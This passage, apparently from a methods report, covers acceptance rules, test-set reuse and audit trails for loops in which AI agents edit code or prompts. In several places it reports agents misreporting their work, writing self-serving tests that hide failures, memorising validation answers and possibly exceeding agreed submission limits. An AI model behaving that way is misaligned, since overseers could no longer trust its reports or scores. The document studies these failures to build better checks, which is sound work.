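A project with 100,000 labelled items can set aside 8,000 for a test set, but a project with only 5,000 can use nested cross-validation instead. This method repeats the whole search several times and keeps a different part of the data for testing each time. With five outer parts, five inner parts and 50 fixed candidates, Baygin and colleagues' formula gives 5 × (5 × 50 + 1) = 1,255 training runs. A coding agent writes new candidates during the search, so the developer would also need a fresh agent, with no memory of the other searches, for each outer part. The result estimates how well the search procedure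 works, not how good one particular program is.

### Refreshing or retiring a test set

Once a test result has influenced a decision, the developer needs a new test set for the next unbiased measurement. The old one can join the training or validation data. Baygin and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when anyone may open the test set, so that nobody can use a disappointing result as an excuse to look again.

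A developer who expects several rounds of development can prepare by dividing a large reserve into sealed sets. A reserve of 40,000 items makes five sets of 8,000, each just large enough to detect a one-point gain in the example above. Smaller sets would allow more tests, but each test would miss more real improvements.

Newly collected data may also be harder or easier than the old data. Recht and colleagues' new test images, for example, were probably slightly harder. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measurements for cases where both the model and the test data change over time. Learning is the model's improvement on current data, potential is the change in performance caused by the change in data, and retention is how well the model keeps what it learned earlier.

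To separate these effects, a developer can score both the old and the new program on the new test set. Suppose the old program scored 85% on the old set, and on the new set it scores 80% and the new program scores 82%. The new program is 2 points better on current data, although comparing its 82% with the earlier 85% would suggest a decline. Scoring the new program on the old set as well would show whether it still handles the earlier cases.

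When a developer replaces the validation set mid-search, the scoring program also has to rescore the incumbent on the new items before it evaluates another candidate. Otherwise, the candidate's score will be compared with one from easier or harder data.

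## What test should a change pass before it is kept?

The acceptance rule decides whether a candidate replaces the current version. A stricter rule accepts fewer false improvements but rejects more real ones. The usual rule, which keeps any candidate with a better validation score, accepts nearly half of all useless edits. Every alternative requires more evidence, so the loop needs larger gains or more validation data to make progress.

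### Noise between runs of unchanged code

A developer can measure how much a score varies by running the unchanged script several times with different random seeds. Suppose five runs score 0.9910, 0.9931, 0.9902, 0.9921 and 0.9896 bits per byte. Their standard deviation, s, is 0.0014. The difference between two single runs varies more, with a standard deviation of √2 × s = 0.0020, because both scores contain noise. To accept only 5% of useless edits, the loop should require a gain of at least 1.645 × 0.0020 = 0.0033. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, and correcting for this with the t distribution raises the threshold to 0.0043.

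A loop that runs each script once would therefore miss most real gains of 0.001. Averaging several runs of both scripts reduces the noise. To detect a true gain g with 80% probability, each script needs about

r = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² × s² / g²

runs. In this example that is 25 runs per script for a gain of 0.001, or more than four hours of five-minute runs for one comparison. A gain of 0.002 needs seven runs per script. A cheaper option is to run every candidate once and repeat only the promising ones. The first score should then not count towards the final comparison, because the loop picked the candidate for having a good one. The incumbent needs fresh runs for the same reason.

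Scores can vary even when nobody retrains a model. Hu and Tang scored the same starting instruction in many runs. On the school mathematics task, accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%, and up to 9.8% of answers switched between right and wrong from one run to another. On the two sorting tasks, at most 1.5% switched. The server processes questions in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly change the calculations.

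An edit that happens to suit the validation items may score well with every seed, so the developer also needs a test that accounts for the limited number of items.

### Paired tests and SAGE

A paired test compares the current program and the edited one on the same items, counting only those where one is right and the other wrong. An item is a win if the edited program is right and a loss if the current one is. If the edit makes no difference to accuracy, wins and losses are equally likely. Five wins and three losses are then weak evidence of an improvement, because at least five wins in eight would happen by chance 36% of the time. Eight wins and no losses would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time.

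If the candidate and the current version score differently on 10% of 2,000 validation items, the candidate has 200 wins and losses combined. It needs at least 113 wins to pass at the 5% level, which is a measured gain of 1.3 percentage points.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, add a penalty for breaking things that already work. Their loops edit a "skill document", the written instructions that an AI agent follows. An edit can raise the average score while causing the agent to fail tasks it used to solve. For w wins and ℓ losses, their rule keeps an edit only if all three of these conditions hold:

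- w − λℓ is positive, where λ is the penalty for each loss and is at least 1.
- The chance of getting w or more wins is below α, if each of the w + ℓ disagreements had a λ/(1 + λ) chance of being a win.
- The edit breaks no more than a fixed share of the items that the incumbent solved.

Suppose an edit has 12 wins and 3 losses. With λ = 1, this is the ordinary paired test, and the edit passes with a p-value of 0.018. With λ = 2, two wins must offset each loss. The p-value rises to 0.21, so the rule rejects the edit.

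Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with the usual rule on five benchmarks with four language models, giving both the same number of proposed edits. SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing items in pairs accounted for 6.2 of these points, and the significance test added the other 2.5. On LiveMath, a set of mathematics questions, the edits that the usual rule accepted with the model DeepSeek-V4 broke 36.5% of the items the agent had already solved, while the edits that SAGE accepted broke none.

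The final scores have no error bars, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. The fall in broken items is also partly built in, because the rule rejects edits that break many of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test controls the error in a single comparison but not over a whole run that reuses the validation set.

The penalty is less suitable for training code. Retraining a model corrects some answers and breaks others, even if only the seed changes. With 200 disagreements and λ = 2, a candidate would need 145 wins, a measured gain of 4.5 points. That may be reasonable for software whose users rely on particular answers, but it would block most ordinary improvements to a classifier.

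### Many tests, and tests that stop early

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for running many tests, divides the error allowance by the number of comparisons. A run of 200 rounds with eight candidates each makes 1,600 comparisons, so each gets 0.05/1,600, or about 0.003%. A candidate then needs 129 wins out of 200 disagreements, a gain of 2.9 points. The developer has to know the number of comparisons in advance, and the correction does not cover adaptive reuse.

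Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It treats the comparison as a series of bets:

```
Start with a wealth of 1.
For each validation item:
    score the candidate and the incumbent
    if both are right or both are wrong: skip the item
    if only the candidate is right:  multiply the wealth by 1.5
    if only the incumbent is right:  multiply the wealth by 0.5
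    if the wealth reaches 20: keep the candidate and stop
If the items run out: discard the candidate.
```

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair at best and the expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The loop can therefore check the wealth after every item without raising the error rate above 5%. With an ordinary test, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result would push the error rate above 5%.

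Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ = 25.6. Each loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. If the programs disagree on 10% of items, the candidate needs a true gain of more than 2.6 points. With a smaller gain, it usually loses wealth as the test goes on, and more validation data will not help. Betting a tenth of the wealth instead of half would lower the required gain to about 0.5 points, but the test would need around 6,000 items to confirm a gain of one point.

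Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that revised their own instructions, with a validation set of 40 items. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence, and removing it was the only large improvement available. Over five runs with each of two models, the usual rule kept about three changes per run, of which 30 to 42% were false improvements. PACE kept only the removal of the harmful sentence. With the larger model, accuracy rose by 74 points under PACE and by 54 under the usual rule, but the second figure varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. An ordinary paired test did as well as PACE here, but PACE could stop early, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule.

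When Shawn made the harmful sentence milder, PACE gained 14 points and the usual rule gained 18. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. The usual rule kept 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE kept fewer than one. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under the usual rule. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in early runs, but it did not recur in their pre-registered study.

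PACE limits the error for each candidate separately, so a long run can still accept some useless edits. Shawn also tried a correction across rounds, but its strictest setting missed the one real improvement.

### REUSE

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE to cover a whole run, including the effects of adaptive reuse. The candidates can come from any agent, as long as it learns about the validation set only through the decisions to keep or discard. Each round works as follows:

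1. The agent writes K candidates, using training data, practice data and the earlier decisions.
2. A separate program compares each candidate with the incumbent on the validation set, using the exact paired test.
3. The program calculates this round's error allowance, δ. A candidate passes if its probability in the paired test is at most δ/2. The other half of the allowance pays for an estimate of the size of the gain.
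4. If several candidates pass, the program keeps the one with the largest measured gain.
5. The agent learns which candidate, if any, the program kept. It sees no scores.

The agent sees only decisions, as with Bertran and colleagues' one-bit feedback, so we can count the possible histories, each of which leads to one set of candidates. REUSE applies this counting to each decision by dividing the error allowance among all the comparisons that could have happened, including the vast majority that never do.

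If p changes have passed before round t, the loop could have kept them in C(t − 1, p) different combinations of rounds, with K possible winners each time. The allowance for each comparison is

δ = α / ( t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) ).

The factors t(t + 1) and (p + 1)(p + 2) spread the allowance over all possible rounds and numbers of kept changes. The reciprocals of each factor add up to 1 over an infinite series, so the developer does not have to fix the length of the run in advance. The allowances for all possible comparisons add up to at most α. With α = 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every change kept during the run is a real improvement.

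Take eight candidates per round. In round 1, each comparison gets

δ = 0.05 / (2 × 2 × 1 × 8) ≈ 0.0016.

In round 50, after three retained changes, it gets

δ = 0.05 / (2,550 × 20 × 18,424 × 4,096) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

By then there are about 9.4 million possible histories with three retained changes, and eight candidates for each, which makes 75 million comparisons.

Sun and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the smallest gain the test can reliably detect. With n validation items and disagreement on a share d of them, it is

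√( 2d × ln(2/δ) / n ).

With 2,000 items and 10% disagreement, the required gain is 2.7 points in round 1 and 5.7 points in round 50. It only roughly doubles, even though the allowance shrinks by a factor of about 100 billion, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. With 10,000 items, the required gains are 1.2 and 2.6 points.

The exact test is slightly less strict than the formula. The following table shows what a candidate needs under each rule, with 200 disagreements among 2,000 items:

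| Rule | Wins needed | Measured gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any improvement | 101 | 0.1 |
| Paired test at 5% | 113 | 1.3 |
| REUSE, round 1 | 123 | 2.3 |
| Paired test corrected for 1,600 comparisons | 129 | 2.9 |
| PACE, if it has not accepted the candidate earlier | 129 | 2.9 |
| SAGE with λ = 2, ignoring its cap on broken items | 145 | 4.5 |
| REUSE, round 50 after three retained changes | 154 | 5.4 |

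Sun and colleagues prove that much of REUSE's growing strictness is unavoidable if the rule has to withstand any possible agent. For a related class of rules, they construct an agent that uses the rule's decisions to find random patterns favoured by the validation set, then combines them into a worthless candidate that passes. This resembles Blum and Hardt's attack on leaderboards. An agent that is only trying to improve a script is unlikely to do this, so the rule may be stricter than an ordinary run requires.

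### The forest-cover experiment

In the forest-cover experiment, Sun and colleagues ran each rule 30 times with each size of validation set. The language model did not edit code freely. It proposed changes to a list of settings, such as the type of classifier, the input features and the learning rate, and could change at most two per candidate. The table gives totals for false improvements and averages for the gain on held-out data:

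| Rule | False improvements, 2,000 items | Real gain (points) | False improvements, 10,000 items | Real gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate if it improves the score | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| Paired test at 5% | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| Paired test corrected for 1,600 comparisons | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

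REUSE eliminated false improvements without reducing the average gain. With 2,000 items, the final validation score overstated the gain by 0.43 points when the loop kept the best candidate and by 0.05 points with REUSE, which is within the margin of error of zero. The false improvements did little damage, though. The worst one lowered performance by 0.89 points, and loops that accepted them ended up with equally good programs.

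REUSE made much more progress than the corrected paired test with 2,000 items, which is surprising because both are strict. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two loops used the practice set, another 20,000 labelled items. All the agents saw scores on these items, but the other rules tested every candidate on the validation set. Under REUSE, the agent developed a draft on the practice set and submitted it for validation only after it passed a screen there. In ten further runs with 2,000 validation items, REUSE used the validation set an average of only 4.3 times per run.

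Screening also makes the test less strict. If the loop submits a single candidate each time and counts only submissions as rounds, K is 1. A fourth submission after three retained changes then gets an allowance of 0.05/400 = 0.000125, and the smallest detectable gain is 3.1 points instead of 5.7. Sun and colleagues also tried the method without the draft, using the validation set in every round. This version again made no false improvements, but with 2,000 items it kept only one change per run, compared with about three for the full method.

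The draft may also explain why four of the 30 REUSE runs with 2,000 items gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, while no run with any other rule gained more than 7.44. The other 26 REUSE runs averaged 6.5 points, less than the 7.04 for keeping the best candidate, so the two rules have equal averages only because of those four runs.

In a cleaner comparison, Sun and colleagues ran REUSE with and without the final test, ten times each, with 10,000 validation items. They shrank the practice set to 500 items and loosened the screen so that more bad candidates would reach the test. The loops with the test kept 47 changes, all of them real improvements, and the test rejected nine candidates that were not. The loops without the test kept six false improvements, though the final programs were about equally good in both cases.

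The experiment trained each candidate once, always with the same seed. REUSE's guarantee therefore applies to the particular trained models, not to the training scripts.

### Do stricter rules lead to better programs?

In their pre-registered study, Hu and Tang compared the usual rule with three stricter ones:

- The ordinary paired test at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm, which picks the best candidate on half of the validation items and keeps it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
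- A calibrated rule, which uses earlier pilot runs to estimate how often edits help and by how much, then reduces the measured gains accordingly.

The table shows the gain in held-out accuracy with 16 validation items, averaged over eight runs:

| Rule | TREC, small model | TREC, larger model | Banking77 | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate if it improves the score | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
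| Paired test at 5% | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| Calibrated rule | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |

None of the stricter rules beat the usual one overall. The calibrated rule finished 2.1 points behind on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead. Select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind, which could be due to chance. The paired test kept only three changes in 32 runs and missed most of the possible progress on TREC. The usual rule kept 69 changes. Of these, 19 lowered held-out accuracy, but the others more than made up for it on TREC.

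The stricter rules did better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions, each on newly drawn validation items. With 16 items, the usual rule lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the calibrated rule raised it by 0.28, mainly because it accepted 8% of changes instead of 44%. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful. PACE raised accuracy by only 0.02 points per decision because it needs eight more wins than losses, which rarely happens with 16 items. In a complete run on a reused set, a current version that scored well by luck already blocks many later edits, which may be why extra strictness didn't help there.

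These results seem to contradict the success of REUSE, but the two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Sun and colleagues | Hu and Tang |
|---|---|---|
| Validation items | 2,000 or 10,000 | 16 or 64 for the stricter rules |
| What the loop changed | Settings of a classifier | Written instructions for a language model |
| Typical edits | Several real gains available from a basic starting program | Mostly harmful after the first rewrite |
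| What the proposing model saw | Scores on 20,000 practice items, plus validation scores under every rule except REUSE | Four mistakes from a separate pool of 256 items |

The number of items matters most. Hu and Tang did not test REUSE, which could hardly have worked with 16 items because, with four candidates per round, a candidate would need ten wins and no losses to pass in the first round. A strict test can also limit progress when data is short. In the forest-cover results, the corrected paired test gained 2.35 points with 2,000 items and 6.90 with 10,000.

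In the forest-cover experiment, keeping the best-scoring candidate produced a final program about as good as the best of the stricter rules did, and Hu and Tang found nothing reliably better. SAGE is the main exception, and its test may have helped more because edits to its skill documents often broke a large share of the tasks the agent had already solved.

A developer who only wants a good final program can often use a loose rule for keeping changes, provided that the validation set is large and harmful edits do little damage. A stricter rule is better when each kept change has to be reliable, for example because the developer plans to apply the changes to a larger model or publish them as findings.

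### Reporting the gain after the search

A developer can let the search keep changes under a loose rule and still make a reliable claim about the total gain by measuring the final result on data that the search has not used.

Hu and Tang tested a version of this that needs few evaluations. They scored the original instruction and the latest incumbent on 64 items not used in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 validation items uses to score its candidates. Those loops had overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average. With the 64 extra items, the average error fell to zero and the typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. With 128 extra items, the typical error fell to 4.4 points.

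An estimate that can easily be wrong by 5.7 points is useful for checking a reported gain of 25 points, but useless for checking a gain of one point. Hu and Tang recommend publishing the held-out score and its standard error alongside the score used for selection. They also tried to correct the reported gain without new data, by shrinking each measured gain according to the noise in the log. This removed most of the bias on average, but with 16 items it left errors of up to 8.5 points on individual tasks.

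REUSE can calculate a guaranteed minimum for the real gain from the validation set itself. It certified an average gain of 3.1 points out of a real 7.0 with 2,000 items, and 5.3 out of 7.2 with 10,000. The certified figure was below the measured held-out gain in all 60 runs. This helps a developer who has no fresh data, but the guarantee can leave more than half of the real gain unconfirmed.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a reporting method called SIREN for searches that end with a shortlist of programs:

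1. Stop the search and freeze the shortlist.
2. Take a pool of items that the search did not use and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every program on the first half. Give each program a weight that rises with its score.
4. Score the programs on the second half and calculate their weighted average.
5. Repeat with other random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
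6. Calculate a confidence interval that accounts for each item's effect on both the weights and the scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 language models and two methods of searching for better instructions. They compared it with the common practice of scoring the whole shortlist on the pool and reporting the top score. On average, the top score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of that value.

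This comparison exaggerates the effect of luck, because the reference value uses SIREN's own weights. In the main experiments, each weight is proportional to e raised to the program's score, where the score is a fraction between 0 and 1. Two programs that score 35% and 30% get weights of 51% and 49%. SIREN therefore reports roughly the shortlist's average performance, and the best program may really be better than that.

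Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that picks the single best program on one half of the items, scores it on the other half, and averages the results over several splits. Its estimates were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the top score on the full pool. This gap is a better guide to how much of the top score was luck, although it may slightly overstate it, because choosing with half the items sometimes picks a worse program. This version is also more useful to a developer who plans to use only the winner.

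## What should an audit trail record, and what can it show?

Bertran and colleagues' error margin for one-bit feedback holds only if the agent stayed within the agreed number of submissions and had no other access to the validation answers. Nobody can check either condition from the final program and its score. Checking them requires an audit trail, a record of every attempt, kept or discarded, that lets others check and replay the run.

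| What to record | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| The objective, acceptance rule and stopping rule, fixed before the run | Whether anyone changed the goal or extended the run until the result looked good |
| Every attempt, including crashes and discards | How many candidates competed for the best score |
| The code difference between each candidate and the incumbent | Whether the edit matches its description or contains memorised answers |
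| Random seeds and the software environment | Whether the same code gives the same result again |
| Fingerprints of the data and the scorer | Whether every candidate faced the same test |
| The result for each validation item | Whether the gain would pass a paired test |
| Every access to held-out data | Whether the test set is still unused |

An agent could use item-level results to work out the validation answers, so the scoring program should write the full record somewhere the agent can't read or change. In autoresearch, the agent writes the results table itself and keeps it outside version control. If the agent altered or deleted a row, nobody could tell from the repository.

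### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration means writing down the planned analysis before seeing the results. Mitra and Saluja (2026) registered every main comparison, threshold and decision rule before opening the data for *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, their study of written advice to help a small language model use software tools. One piece of advice, to look up the current directory when it is unknown, raised the success rate by an estimated 4.9 percentage points on the 60 tasks used for screening. On 240 held-out tasks, the estimated change was −0.3 points (95% interval −3.7 to +3.1).

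The researchers had also arranged for AI models that had not seen the results to audit the benchmark. The models judged 146 of the 240 held-out tasks defective, mostly because the scorer would mark a correct response wrong. On the remaining tasks, the advice lowered the success rate by 6 points. Someone free to choose the main result after seeing both figures could have reported either "no effect" or "clear harm". The registered rule made the official score the main result, so Mitra and Saluja reported the 6-point drop as a secondary finding, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

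*LoopTitan* (2026) describes a similar system used for a series of language-model experiments run largely by agents. A written specification for each study fixed the models to compare, the settings that could vary, the criteria for an answer and the computing budget. Eleven of the 12 studies also had registered predictions. A fresh agent session that received only the proposed change reviewed it against the specification, and people made the decisions at four points in each study.

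A developer can show that a plan or dataset has not changed by recording its hash. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character fingerprint. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to construct another file with the same one. In a hash-chained registry, like Mitra and Saluja's, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so anyone who altered an old entry would have to recalculate all the later ones.

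The owner of the registry could still do that. Git also lets users give a commit (a saved version) any date. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) acknowledges that its researchers locked their plans with hashes in their own repository, so the evidence for the order of events comes from their own records. A developer can avoid this problem by sending the hash to a public registry or another outside party before the run.

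Hashes also protect only the files they cover. In *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan long experiments, the formal run could start only if the hashes of 167 files matched. This check covered the code, prompts and settings but not the preregistration documents. The researchers had uploaded those documents before the run but recorded their hashes only afterwards.

### Reading one row of the log

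Here is a made-up row from a run with 2,000 validation items:

```
attempt            47
time               2026-11-14 02:31:08 UTC
incumbent          commit 9c41e7a
candidate          commit d20b86f
description        longer warm-up
seed               1042
hash of code run   5e0c...a7  (matches commit: yes)
environment        81f4...3b
training data      c6d2...90
validation data    07ab...e4
scorer             f19e...2d
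validation access  no. 52
correct answers    candidate 1,654, incumbent 1,640
item results       109 wins, 95 losses (saved in 047.csv)
reply to agent     improved
verdict            keep
test-set accesses  0
```

The scoring program numbers each access to the validation set, so a reviewer can compare its count with the log of attempts. Suppose the log lists 48 attempts, counting the original script as attempt 0, and four of them crashed before scoring. The program should have returned 44 scores, but the latest is numbered 52, so eight accesses are missing from the log. The agent may have scored some drafts by hand, or the system may have repeated some runs after a network failure. If the plan allowed 50 submissions, the run has exceeded that limit and the promised error margin no longer applies.

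The item results also let the reviewer apply a stricter rule than the loop did. If the edit made no difference, the edited code would still win at least 109 of the 204 disagreements about 18% of the time. A rule that required significance at the 5% level in a paired test would therefore have rejected the edit, which the loop kept.

To replay the change, the reviewer would:

1. Compare the two commits and confirm that the only difference is the longer warm-up.
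2. Rebuild the software environment and check the hashes of the data and the scorer.
3. Run both versions with seed 1042 and compare the answers with the saved item results.
4. Run both versions with several new seeds.
5. Score them on items that the search has not used.

Repeating the run with seed 1042 only checks that the record is accurate, because an edit that scored higher by luck will do so again with the same seed and the same items. Runs with new seeds and new items test whether the edit is a real improvement.

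### How exact can a replay be?

*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes a loop that commits the training script, the list of input features and the scores after every attempt. Anyone can rerun the script from an old commit and compare the output with the original byte for byte. An exact match is harder to get for neural networks on GPUs, because small changes in the order of calculations can change the result. For these, a reviewer has to decide in advance how large a difference to accept, for example twice the standard deviation across repeated runs.

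The software environment can also change. In their survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), Zhou, Hu and colleagues note that recording tool versions makes many results repeatable, but only while the surrounding environment stays available. A container image with a hash solves much of this by packaging the code with the exact software it needs. Few researchers publish one. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that none of the eight agent papers it examined fully disclosed such an image, though only one person scored the papers.

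Rerunning a program is much easier than repeating the search that produced it. Zhao and colleagues recorded every edit their medical agent made but did not control the randomness in the agent's replies, so a second search would probably try different edits. The company that runs the language model may also have replaced it by then. A developer who saves each request and reply can at least retrace the original search without calling the model again. The research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) keeps such records and a command that regenerates all the reported numbers, tables and figures from them.

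### The records of the recitation study

The comparison of Claude Code and Codex on Quran recitations has one of the more complete public records. The agents had to commit each edit before testing it, then log the time, the commit, each part of the score and whether they kept the edit. The researchers hashed the dataset and the evaluation code before the first run. When they later corrected a wrong label, they released the corrected dataset as version 1.1 and stated that both studies had used version 1. Readers can therefore see why the reference answers score about 0.008 in the first study and exactly 0 in the released data.

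*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* also explains what happened to failed runs. The researchers had decided beforehand that each run must be one uninterrupted session, so they repeated two runs that a network outage had cut short. Without such a rule, a researcher could keep the interrupted runs that scored well and repeat the others. The researchers also repeated the contaminated runs and published the discarded logs. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from business tasks, also keeps failed or contaminated attempts for audit and replaces them under the original protocol.

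Anyone can rerun the script that counted verse numbers in the final programs, and the count requires no judgement. But the script can miss other forms of memorisation, including some that a reviewer has to read the code to find. For example, one Codex program divided a transcript differently if certain words were absent, a rule that fitted a single recording.

The agents in this study undid failed edits with a Git reset, which removes the commit from the current branch. Git eventually deletes commits that no branch, tag or other reference points to, so a log can list attempts whose code no longer exists. Tagging every attempt's commit before the reset preserves its code.

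### A locked scorer and an altered script

TDAD is a tool that shows coding agents which software tests an edit might break. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) describe a loop in which Claude Code tried to improve the tool. To prevent gaming, they made the evaluation script read-only and checked its SHA-256 hash. The loop kept four of 15 changes, including two that left the main score unchanged. They report that the share of issues an agent fixed with the tool's help rose from 12% to 60% on a set of ten issues.

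A success rate on ten issues must be a multiple of 10% unless it is averaged over several runs. The starting success rate of 12% fits three issues out of 25, and the starting rate of 28% for producing any patch fits seven. The "before" and "after" scores may therefore come from different sets of issues. A hash of the issue list and a result for each issue would reveal this, which a hash of the evaluation script would not. In a separate test on 25 issues, the agent fixed eight with the tool and six without it.

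An O'Reilly article describes a failure in the training script rather than the scorer. An engineer left an agent running autoresearch overnight on a rented GPU. It ran 40 experiments, kept nine changes and reduced the validation loss by 5.9%. Then progress stopped. The engineer read the logs and found that a linter, a program that tidies code automatically, had been changing a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 whenever the agent saved the file.

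The agent committed the script with the value it had chosen, but the linter altered the file before the run began. The agent looked only at the differences between commits, so it saw nothing wrong. If the incumbent's score came from a run at 0.5, the loop was comparing it with candidates that differed from it in two ways, one of them unintended. The article does not identify the first affected experiment. It puts the loss at roughly four hours of computing, but 40 five-minute runs add up to only three hours and 20 minutes of training.

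The engineer's remedy is to check the file before each experiment. In the sample row above, the hash of the code that ran serves as this check. It is safer to copy the committed script into a new read-only folder and run it from there, so that no other program can change it before it runs.

### When the agent writes the record

An agent's account of its own work can be wrong even when the agent is not trying to deceive anyone. *RECLAIM* (2026) asked four agents to reproduce results from machine-learning papers. The agents claimed success in 128 cases, but an auditor confirmed 73, so at least 55 of the claims were wrong. In other cases, an agent reproduced a result without claiming it.

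Explanations in a log deserve similar caution. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) had a language model propose candidates in an evolutionary search and state its confidence and reasons for each. The stated confidence did not match the candidates' performance. Turning off the self-reports made no detectable difference to the search, so the reasons may have had little to do with its progress. A note such as "longer warm-up stabilises training" is a hypothesis that a reviewer can test, and the code diff is better evidence of what the agent changed.

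The problem is worse if the agent also writes the tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, the models revised both the programs and the tests. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of the 35 did worse than random play in a hidden evaluation.

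Two details make this result less dramatic. Six of the 15 programs were for Pong, where they scored the minimum of −21, only 0.3 points below random play's −20.7. The hidden evaluation also changed how the games behaved, for example by sometimes repeating an action, so some programs may have failed because of the new conditions. Even so, a reader who had only a log of the models' own scores could not have seen these failures coming.

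Allowing the models only to strengthen their tests lowered the final score on the game Breakout for four of six models. Guo and colleagues then added a hidden test that compared each new program with the current one. The models saw only whether the loop had accepted the new program, and all six did better. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of proposals, the average Breakout score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the models' own tests decided whether to replace the current program, and 15.4 with the hidden test. Most of the gain over no protection therefore came from not overwriting a good program.

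### Why a complete log can't correct a reused score

A reviewer can use a complete log to count the candidates, find leaked answers and see when the agent changed direction. But the log can't make a validation score that guided the search an unbiased estimate. When Hu and Tang used only the log to correct reported gains, large errors remained on some tasks. All the candidates in a run are scored on the same items, so chance can raise or lower their scores together, and the log contains no other items to compare them with.

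New data has to supply the information an audit trail can't. Shin (2026) adapted an agent loop to search for better ways of combining economic forecasts, logged the search, and then tested the methods on data held back until the search ended. Readers can see from the log how many methods the agent tried before it found a good one, a number economists often leave out of their papers.

The order of events also matters. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes freezing and hashing each candidate before anyone draws the data for its audit, so that the hash proves nobody adjusted the candidate to suit that data. It also proposes that researchers report which harmful changes were accepted and which good ones were rejected, which requires measuring the rejected candidates reliably too. The protocol has not yet been tested with real agents.

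### What published studies report

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 114 studies of AI systems that improve themselves or other AI systems. In 90 of them, the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving, meaning that its improvements help it to make further improvements. The table shows how often those studies reported three kinds of evidence:

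| Evidence | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks, even if the separation was partial or unclear | 90% |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in choosing changes | 60% |
| At least two complete reruns of the loop, with independent evaluation | 22% |

A person independently classified a random sample of the studies and found lower figures, 45% for unused tasks and 14% for reruns. The census counts only reported checks, so it may miss some that researchers ran. But when a paper doesn't report these checks, readers can't tell whether the gain would hold on new tasks or whether a second run would find one at all.

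Claims that the improvement process itself had become better had even less support. Only four of the 26 studies that made this claim compared an earlier and a later version of the process from the same starting point and with the same budget. An audit trail makes this comparison possible afterwards if it preserves the starting program and each version of the agent's own code.

### What the law requires

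The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they are in use. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These logs help trace problems after release, but they would not show how an agent developed the model.

The Act's rules on technical documentation are closer to an audit trail. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must describe how it developed, validated and tested the system, and which data it used. The documentation must include test logs and dated, signed test reports, and the provider must keep it for ten years. The Act does not explicitly require a record of every discarded candidate or every use of a validation set.

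These duties do not apply yet. According to a July 2026 report in The National Law Review, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

US FDA guidance lets makers of medical AI seek approval for future changes through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and documents the work under its quality system.

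Such a plan resembles a preregistration, since the company sets the data, tests and acceptance criteria before it has a new model. The guidance recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the company can verify. A plan that let an agent rewrite any part of a training script would probably be too broad. Retraining a fixed model on new scans, with stated performance limits, is much closer to what the FDA describes.
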